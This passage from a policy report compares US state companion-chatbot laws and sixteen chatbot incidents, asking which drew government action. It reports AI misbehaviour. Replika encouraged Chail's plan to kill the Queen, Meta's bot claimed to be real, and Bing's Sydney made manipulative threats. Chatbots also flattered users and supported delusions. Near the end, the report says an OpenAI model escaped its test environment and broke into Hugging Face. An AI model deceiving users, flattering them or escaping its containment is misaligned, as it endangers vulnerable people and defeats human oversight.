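| Requires regular independent audits | Relies on companies' own reports |
| Counts how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | Counts how often the company referred users to a crisis service |
| Exempts only customer-service bots | Also exempts other business tools, some video-game characters and some voice assistants |

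The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, withdrew its support on September 7, saying that the amendments would give parents "a false sense of protection". California's pediatricians also withdrew theirs, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). In April, the pediatricians had specifically praised the limits on unpredictable rewards.

The change to the annual reports drew less attention, but it removed the most useful number, which was how often chatbots brought up suicide. That count would have measured the products' behavior directly. A count of referrals is much harder to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the company detected distress better, or if the chatbot had more users.

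TechNet and other trade groups objected that the definition of a companion chatbot still included general assistants, and argued that only the attorney general should be able to sue, according to a September analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Legislators kept both the broad definition and injured users' right to sue.

### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a company that offers a companion chatbot must:

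- disclose that the chatbot is artificial if it could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

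Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 would mean little to a family whose child had died, but it could add up when a fault harms many people slightly. If one violation injured each of 100,000 users, the company would owe at least $100 million. TechNet warned of liability for trivial glitches, such as a missed three-hour reminder. That fear seems exaggerated, because a user would have to show that the missed reminder had injured them.

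After the signing, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to "speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide", according to Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law is weaker than that, because it requires a company to have a protocol for preventing harmful content, which can fail. It's also not clear that the law would have changed the Raine case. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, so a rule about what the chatbot must do after the first referral would have been more relevant.

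### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York's first companion chatbot law, which took effect two months before California's, has no special rules for minors. Washington and Oregon passed their laws in March 2026. The table relies mostly on Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) and, for New York, on Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

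| | New York's first law | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice to adults | Every three hours | If the chatbot could seem human | At the start and every three hours | If the chatbot could seem human |
| Reminders to minors | Same as adults | Every three hours | At the start and every hour | Every three hours |
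| When rules for minors apply | No special rules | Company knows the user's age | Company knows, or aims the chatbot at minors | Company knows or has reason to believe |
| Limits on encouraging minors' attachment | None | None | Extensive | Some |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Attorney general and injured users | Injured users |

All four laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon's goes furthest, because it requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot will intervene if a user remains suicidal after getting a referral. Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, points out that Oregon doesn't define this "additional intervention". It could be as little as a more sympathetic reply or as much as a phone call from a person.

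Oregon's law applies only to chatbots designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal conversation. It may not cover a general assistant that discusses emotional topics only when the user raises them, even if a teenager confides in it every night.

Washington's law deals more with how chatbots treat users. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from praising minors excessively to foster attachment, forming romantic bonds with them, pleading with them not to leave, or encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents. Companies must also keep chatbots from claiming to be human when someone asks. This rule protects users of any age, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

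A rule like that would have applied to Big sis Billie, the Meta chatbot that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was real. The notice California requires might not have helped him, because his chat already had one, and it had scrolled out of sight.

### The vetoed bill and its successor

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that did not meet basic safety requirements. Newsom objected that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill and so had reason to play down its flaws, instead blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

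Much of AB 1064 came back within a year in SB 1119. Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the bill and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

According to Padilla's office, the new law restores the independent audits that legislators had cut from SB 243. Companies must also assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it, and use an age signal that another California law requires. For children, the default settings must limit time and memory and turn off notifications, and only a parent can change them. The company must tell a parent about a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Families can sue over several kinds of violation, including failing to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery or replies that isolate a child from friends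 and family.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI, Meta and Google had been pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). OpenAI may have decided that Adam's Law would affect it little, since it had launched ChatGPT for Teens three weeks before. Opposing a law named after a boy whose parents it was fighting in court would also have looked bad.

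New York followed on October 28 with a second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to minors, including flattery, sexually explicit messages, encouragement of secrecy and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties can include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data. Companies must check ages by several methods, at least one of which can't rely on government identification, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

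These newer laws are harder to apply than a rule about reminders. Gluck told Levy that New York's wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot praises a student's essay, for example, an official would need to see many conversations to tell whether it was giving feedback on a good essay or flattering the student by praising every essay.

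They are also more likely to face a free-speech challenge because they restrict what a chatbot may write. Padilla acknowledged constitutional concerns about the milder SB 243, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). By April 2025, courts had blocked two California laws on children's use of the internet while lawsuits continued. In the Setzer case, Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

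### Twelve states

Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. California and New York were already counted when they passed their later laws, so the total was apparently still twelve in early December.

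MultiState, which tracks state legislation, had already counted twelve in June, but it named only eleven and described Hawaii's bill as awaiting the governor's signature. It also dated all the laws to 2026, although New York and California had passed their first ones in 2025. Arizona isn't on either list because Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed its bill in June.

The total also depends on the definition. Tobey and colleagues mention at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots. Seven of those states aren't among the twelve, so including them would bring the total to at least 19. Many more bills failed or stalled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

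### How companies influenced the bills

In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six similar 2026 bills, from Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, and found that each resembled Oregon's new law but had changes that would help companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused Meta and Google from complying. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases to those brought by the attorney general, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

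Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, said he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". His group objected to the provisions on age, arguing that Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people use their products. Bagchi said no company can verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy.

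The similar wording is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who wrote the bills, since legislators often copy other states' bills without a lobbyist's help. The final laws also suggest that the companies' influence had limits. Colorado and Georgia now require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Hawaii's final law lacks the exceptions for business chatbots that the other eleven states allow, according to Tobey and colleagues.

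### Congress and the states

Companies that don't want to follow different rules in each state have asked Congress for a single national law. Such a law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could override stricter state laws. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave children in New York or California with less protection than they have now.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he exempted child safety from the federal override he wanted Congress to pass.

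Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act a month after the parents' testimony. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and make companies verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would leave more to families by letting parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

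The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June 2026. Forty-four attorneys general objected that it would limit states' power to pass and enforce stronger protections, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act*. Such a law would take some power from the attorneys general themselves, but their objection is still sound, because states acted while Congress debated. None of these bills appeared to have become law by early December 2026.

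### Rules in other countries

Most governments elsewhere have relied on broader laws. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Britain's Online Safety Act still did not cover many private conversations with chatbots, a gap Ofcom described in the Grok case.

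Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025 that require companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material encouraging self-harm away from minors. China's draft rules of December 2025 would have required a member of the company's staff to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. No US state law in the comparison above clearly requires this.

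### Whether the laws reflect a moral panic

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a rush to protect children, and that legislators are now copying flawed rules for social media, such as age checks and bans, that cut children off from useful tools. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose also opposes time limits and warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat.

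Ambrose still accepts that recent suicides and shootings "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". Ambrose's recommended alternatives include better parental controls, rules for children's conversations about suicide, and an optional "child flag" that parents could set once on a device and that apps would have to respect.

The criticism is persuasive about some measures. A company can't identify children without checking or estimating everyone's age, and some adults have already been stuck in ChatGPT's version for teenagers. A reminder every three hours that a chatbot isn't human does very little for someone who already knows that and loves it anyway. People in the political debate have also often treated the claims in lawsuits as established facts.

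"Moral panic" is a poor description of the concern as a whole. Meta approved written rules that allowed romantic conversations with children, and testers posing as 13-year-olds got harmful advice from ChatGPT. Neither finding depends on proving that a chatbot caused a death. Sycophancy isn't just a scapegoat either. OpenAI withdrew an update because it was sycophantic, and experiments have found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to apologize.

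Ambrose relies too heavily on parental controls. OpenAI's take effect only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and its alerts usually failed in tests. The children at greatest risk may be those whose parents don't know which apps they use. A device-level flag is a better idea because each company wouldn't have to guess users' ages, and Adam's Law already relies on a similar signal. So the two sides disagree less about how to identify children than about what chatbots should be allowed to do once a company knows the user is a child.

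### Whether any law has made a difference

No published study appears to show that a companion chatbot law has reduced suicides, self-harm or dependence. This is unsurprising because nine of the twelve states' laws hadn't taken effect by early December 2026, and California won't receive its first company reports until July 2027.

Even a successful law's effect would be hard to detect in the number of deaths, for the same reason that a small harm from chatbots would be. Californians make up about 11% of Americans, so on the rough national estimate given earlier, about 2,400 ChatGPT users in the state would die by suicide each year. If SB 243 prevented 1% of those deaths, the drop of about 24 would be hard to distinguish from the normal yearly variation of about 50. Comparing California with other states wouldn't solve the problem, because companies often change a chatbot for the whole country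 at once.

Changes to the products are easier to see, but they are hard to attribute to a law. OpenAI introduced break reminders before Newsom signed SB 243. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors 16 days after the signing, but SB 243 didn't require a ban, and the company was also facing lawsuits and an FTC inquiry.

In the best available test of crisis referrals, conducted by Common Sense Media nearly eight months after SB 243 took effect, ChatGPT named a hotline in fewer than a quarter of its replies to prompts that called for crisis support. This suggests that requiring a protocol doesn't ensure that a teenager in trouble will see a hotline number. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because some of those prompts may not have expressed suicidal thoughts clearly enough to trigger the law's referral requirement.

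The laws that take effect in January 2027 will be easier to evaluate because they restrict specific kinds of replies. Researchers could send the same prompts from teenagers' accounts in New York before and after January 1 and count how often a chatbot claims to have feelings or encourages a child to keep a secret.

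## What set apart the incidents that drew strong action

The deaths of two teenage boys led to new state laws on companion chatbots, but the deaths of two men, one in Belgium and one in New Jersey, led to none. Three governments blocked Grok over images, although nobody had died. Comparing these cases gives some idea of why governments acted on some and not others.

### Sixteen incidents compared

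The table gives the strongest known response to each incident from the company and from any government or court. Lags are counted from the date a case became public and are approximate where the exact date isn't known. For example, Adam Raine's parents sued on August 26, 2025, and Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, a lag of 380 days. Counting from Adam's death would add 137 days.

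"Private claim" means that a private person's lawsuit or formal complaint helped bring about a response. "Law that fitted" means an existing law that someone used, or plausibly could have used, against the company.

| Incident | Worst harm reported | Named victim | Minor | Text public | Private claim | Law that fitted | Strongest company response | Strongest state response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
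| Tay, 2016 | Racist posts | No | No | Yes | No | None obvious | Withdrawn, under 1 day | None known |
| Luda, 2020 | Slurs, private data | No | No | Yes | No | Privacy | Suspended, weeks | Fine, about 4 months |
| Replika and minors, 2023 | Sexual replies | No | Yes | Tests | No | Privacy | Erotic role-play removed, days after the order | Order, lag unclear; fine 798 days after the order |
| Bing's "Sydney", 2023 | Manipulative talk | Yes | No | Yes | No | None obvious | Chat limit, 1 day | None known |
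| Chai, 2023 | Death | Pseudonym | No | Excerpts | No | Privacy, unused | Crisis message, days | None known |
| Tessa, 2023 | Diet advice | Yes | No | Yes | No | Untested | Withdrawn, 1 day | None known |
| ChatGPT, Walters, 2023 | False accusation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Defamation | None known | Court ruled for OpenAI, about 2 years |
| Replika, Chail, 2023 | Armed plot | Yes | No | Yes | No | Privacy, unused | None known | None against the company |
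| Character.AI, Setzer, 2024 | Death | Yes | Yes | Excerpts | Yes | Product liability, undecided | Open-ended chat ended for minors, about 370 days | California's SB 243, about 355 days |
| Gemini, Reddy, 2024 | Message telling him to die | Yes | No | Yes | No | None obvious | Promised a fix, days | None known |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery, support for delusions | No | No | Yes | No | Untested | Rollback began, 3 days | None known |
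| Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | Hateful posts | Yes | No | Yes | No | Turkish speech law | Instruction removed, days | Some posts blocked in Turkey, days |
| Meta, Wongbandue, 2025 | Death | Yes | No | Yes | No | Untested | No change for adults | None known |
| Meta's rules on children, 2025 | Romantic chat allowed | No | Yes | Rules | No | Untested | Teen access to characters paused, about 5 months | Senate investigation, 1 day |
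| ChatGPT, Raine, 2025 | Death | Yes | Yes | Excerpts | Yes | Product liability, undecided | Parental controls, 34 days; teen version, 357 days | Adam's Law, 380 days |
| Grok's images, 2025–26 | Sexualized images of real people | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | No | Laws on sexual images | Feature limited, about 2 weeks | Blocked in three countries, from about 2 weeks |

Six of the 16 incidents drew binding state action: Luda, Replika's treatment of minors, the Setzer and Raine cases, and both Grok cases. The action over Grok's extremist posts was slight, since the Turkish court blocked only some posts.

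### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

The Chail case involved an armed man, a famous target and thousands of saved messages, but no authority is known to have acted against the company behind the chatbot. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest account of the case.

In early 2021 Chail, then 19, decided to kill Queen Elizabeth II, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought a crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

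Chail named his Replika companion Sarai and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it before his arrest, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. That averages over 200 a day. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it answered, "I'm impressed." According to AP's *A man was encouraged by a chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (2023), he wrote on December 17 that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and Sarai replied, "That's very wise." Five days later he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

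Sarai also discouraged him. When Chail said on December 11 that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would not let him die the next day, but agreed that they would be united in death.

The next morning Chail climbed into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen, then dropped the weapon when ordered to. He later told detectives that he had given up because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this explanation. The BBC's report did not mention that the chatbot that had encouraged the attack apparently also helped to end it.

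Three psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis. One thought his loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, the prosecution's expert, didn't think Chail was psychotic but said the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by December but had formed the plan while he was well. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital. Replika's maker wasn't on trial, and Hilliard made no finding about its responsibility.

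By December 28, three days after the arrest, the home secretary had ordered a review of crossbow law, according to Police Professional's *Home Secretary orders review of crossbow laws* (2021). Officials said they had been working on the subject all year. The Home Office's *Controls on the use of crossbows on public safety grounds* (2026) announced plans to ban sales and license existing owners, although 86% of consultation respondents opposed further controls. It cited more recent crossbow attacks as the reason.

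Nothing comparable happened to companion chatbots. A mental health charity called for "urgent regulation". Replika didn't answer the BBC, AP's emails to the company bounced, and its listed phone number was wrong. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Britain's reviewer of terrorism law, Hall (2025), examined how terrorists might use generative AI. DIGIT reports that he discussed Chail and called radicalization by chatbots "the most difficult problem". Hall could advise Parliament but couldn't give Replika orders.

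In February 2026, the British government responded to Grok's images by promising to make chatbot companies protect users from illegal content, Ziady reported for CNN. It did so through the Crime and Policing Bill. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* says the bill became law in April, but ministers still had to write the detailed chatbot rules.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. The crossbow was in the news from the first day, but the public learned about the chatbot Sarai only in 2023, when prosecutors described the messages in court. British officials had a suitable law by then. Italy's Garante used privacy law to block Replika on February 2, 2023, the day before Chail pleaded guilty in London. Britain has similar privacy law, and its regulator took action over Snapchat's chatbot the month Hilliard sentenced Chail. But both regulators were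 concerned about children, and Chail was an adult who had committed a serious crime. He had also hurt nobody, so there was no injured family to campaign for change.

### Which explanations fit

The severity of the harm explains little about which incidents drew strong action. Two of the four deaths in the table led to new laws, and both concerned minors. The fastest binding responses followed posts and images rather than deaths. An even clearer example is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023, which came ten days after a software bug.

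The victim's age mattered much more than whether the victim was named. Four of the five incidents involving minors drew binding state action, compared with two of the other 11. Three of the nine incidents with a named victim drew such action, as did three of the seven without one.

The two Meta cases offer the best comparison, because the same news agency reported both on the same day. One case had a named victim, Thongbue Wongbandue, a grieving family and a complete transcript. The report on Meta's rules identified no injured child. Yet only the rules led to a Senate investigation, and Meta added new protections only for minors.

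The number of cases matters mainly when outsiders can see them. Anyone on X could see Grok's images, which appeared at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, according to figures cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT led to no order. California, however, began work on SB 243 after one publicized death.

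Gomez and colleagues found a similar weakness in the rules on when companies should report AI accidents. They tested their own reporting criteria on ten incidents, including psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbot harm qualified as serious only after they grouped many small cases. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, applies thresholds to single incidents, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so hundreds of separate deaths could fall below them. The researchers suggest watching for an abnormal rise in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud.

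Whether an applicable law existed explains the speed of the response better than anything else in the table. When officials had a law that clearly applied and chose to use it, as with Luda and Grok, they acted within about four months. The Garante could open the Replika case after reading press reports, without a claimant. Families who sued are still waiting for courts to decide whether the companies were liable, and the new laws that followed took about a year. But in the Chai and Chail cases, no official is known to have used the available law.

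Knowing which company is responsible also isn't enough to bring strong action. Richards and colleagues found that many incidents involving large, easily identified technology companies drew few formal responses or none. The greatest demand for new laws followed incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes. The reaction to Grok's images, a similar harm from a known source, fits this pattern.

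The cost of a fix to the company explains companies' responses better than governments' responses. Microsoft, NEDA and OpenAI acted within about three days when the fix cost little or improved the product, while Character.AI took a year to remove something its users loved. Quick fixes may also have given governments less reason to step in, but South Korea still fined Luda's maker after the company had suspended the chatbot.

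Binding action came about in roughly two ways. Officials applied an existing law to something they could see, or a child's death led parents and legislators to campaign for a new law.

This pattern may owe a lot to how the cases were chosen. The sample is small and was hand-picked by someone who already knew the outcomes. It leaves out incidents that never became public, and several entries are judgment calls. Counting the Turkish order as too minor to matter, for example, would leave only one binding response among the 11 incidents that didn't involve minors. If the six binding responses had fallen at random among the 16 incidents, the chance of at least four landing on the five that involved minors would be 1 in 28. But this calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and California's legislators cited Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine together.

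### What theories of policy change predict

Political scientists have long studied why some harms change policy and others don't. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup law. According to a summary of the book, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less effect on policy because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarized.

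Grok's images fit this definition of a focusing event well, and governments reacted as quickly as the theory predicts. The deaths fit it badly because the public learned of them much later: Adam's after 137 days, Wongbandue's after almost 20 weeks and Sewell's after nearly eight months. Each drew attention when a lawsuit or article appeared, so the publicity served as the focusing event. Lawyers and reporters therefore have a much larger role in these cases than after an oil spill.

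The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In his issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before most people care. An alarming event then makes the public demand a quick solution, until people realize what a solution would cost. Interest fades and a long quiet period follows, although agencies and programs created while concern was high may survive. Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts a minority and comes from something that benefits the majority.

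Chatbots meet that condition, since half of American adults use them and few report serious harm. The reaction to Bing's "Sydney" followed the cycle closely, as users soon complained more about the limits than about the chatbot. California's legislature also weakened SB 243 after companies explained its costs. Downs's theory predicts that interest would then decline, but legislators returned within a year to pass a stronger law. The decline may only have been delayed.

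Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes their 1993 idea of a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. Policy can change quickly when the monopoly breaks down.

This theory fits the American record best. Of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws, two passed them in 2025 and ten in 2026. In the same period, people increasingly defined the problem as child safety instead of faulty software, which brought in attorneys general and legislators who had little to do with software faults. One weakness is that the theory doesn't predict when a monopoly will break. The quiet period was also short. ChatGPT was about three years old when the first of these laws took effect, and legislation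 may simply take that long.

### Two faster precedents

American drug law changed faster after a much larger disaster. In the fall of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, that contained the poison diethylene glycol. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Companies didn't then have to test a drug's safety before selling it, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

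Doctors reported the first deaths on October 11, 1937. On June 25, 1938, President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites this as one of several cases in which an industry got rigorous outside oversight only after serious accidents.

California took only about 100 days longer to pass SB 243 after Megan Garcia sued than Congress took to pass the 1938 drug law after the elixir deaths, even though California was responding to far fewer deaths, whose cause was disputed. The larger difference is that the 1938 law could keep a drug off the market, whereas SB 243 mostly requires notices, reminders and a crisis protocol. Congress has passed no companion chatbot law. The cause of the 1937 deaths was also much clearer, because roughly three in ten people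 known to have taken the elixir died, too many to attribute to chance. Congress had also been debating a new drug law since 1933, so it already had a bill to work from.

The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits even faster. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Twenty-two days later, on October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It also said Cruise had not initially shown officials the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide.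 Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

One injury was enough for the state to act against Cruise because the company needed a state permit to operate. The department didn't have to sue or wait for a new law. Chatbot companies generally need no such permit, so an American official who thinks a chatbot is dangerous has to persuade a court or a legislature.

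### Too little, or slowly getting stronger

On a pessimistic reading, even deaths have led only to narrow, late measures. Chai added a crisis message, and no regulator is known to have examined the company. Most of the laws protect minors, although adults also died. No court has held a company liable for a death. The record is similar for other kinds of AI. Xiao and colleagues found some form of remedy, such as compensation, in only 15% of 1,060 incidents, and some sign of reform in 28%.

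A more hopeful reading is that responses build on one another. Newsom signed SB 243 after legislators had removed its audits, and 332 days later Adam's Law restored them. Attorneys general sent a joint letter in August 2025, Kentucky sued 136 days later, and eight states sued on a single day in October 2026. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, compares this to the 1990s, when almost every state sued the tobacco industry and won settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

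The tobacco litigation is an encouraging precedent for the chatbot cases, but it was slow. Mississippi filed the first state suit in May 1994, and the main settlement came four and a half years later. On the same schedule, the chatbot cases would end in mid-2030. The states also had much better evidence against tobacco. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by at least 15, so by the formula used in drug and chemical lawsuits, it accounts for more than 90% of lung cancers among smokers. Nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots and suicide.

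The hopeful reading is more accurate for American children, whose protection has clearly grown since 2024. The pessimistic reading still fits most adults, although Washington's law will bar chatbots from telling users of any age that they are human. Under either reading, the measures may not work, because laws could become stronger without changing chatbots' replies much.

### Chatbot incidents as warning shots

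Some writers treat chatbot incidents as evidence of how people would react to a far larger AI accident. They use "warning shot" for a limited harm or near miss that alerts people to a greater danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people shouldn't wait for one. It lists chatbots that fed suicidal delusions and Grok's "MechaHitler" posts among the warnings so far, and calls humanity's response "a collective shrug".

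*What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* reaches a similar conclusion from Bing's "Sydney". It argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition nothing terrible happened. People who already worry about AI see a narrow escape, while others see a minor bug that the company has patched. Sydney's threats soon became a joke. By contrast, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* predicted that failures such as assistants that "threaten and manipulate their users" would convince most people that there was a serious problem.

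Both sides were partly right, since most Americans want limits on chatbots but more of them use chatbots than before. "Shrug" fairly described the response to Sydney but was premature for the suicides, because at least 11 of the 12 states with companion chatbot laws acted after August 2025. These writers worry most about an AI system escaping human control, which those laws don't address.

Elmore offers a better explanation in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, which argues that a warning shot works if people quickly recognize it as something they already knew would show that AI is dangerous, and if it's clear what to do next. Parents didn't need a new theory of AI to object to sexual conversations with children, and the remedy seemed obvious. There was no obvious law to pass when "Sydney" declared its love for a journalist.

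The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face offers limited evidence of what draws strong action beyond companion chatbots. An OpenAI model broke in after escaping its restricted environment during a test of its hacking ability. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that on August 3, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and 15 attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records. By October, states were including AI break-ins in their lawsuits against OpenAI.

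As with the chatbot cases, the response did not closely track severity. Earlier incidents had drawn much less attention in Washington than the July incident, even though one of them did more damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incident stood out partly because the AI companies stressed its importance.

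The fact that people ignored Sydney does not mean they would ignore a catastrophe. Most harmful conversations are private, and their role in a death is hard to prove. A large accident could be sudden, public and plainly caused by AI, and Birkland's theory predicts the strongest reaction under those conditions. But the accident might not involve children or fall under an existing law, the two factors that mattered most in the chatbot cases.

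A strong reaction may still target the wrong thing. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that COVID-19 didn't lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, and that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had wanted to remove Iraq's government before the attacks. Officials under pressure tend to use whatever plan they already have. In 1937 Congress already had a drug bill that addressed the problem, but when Chail was arrested, the Home Office had been working on rules for crossbows rather than chatbots.
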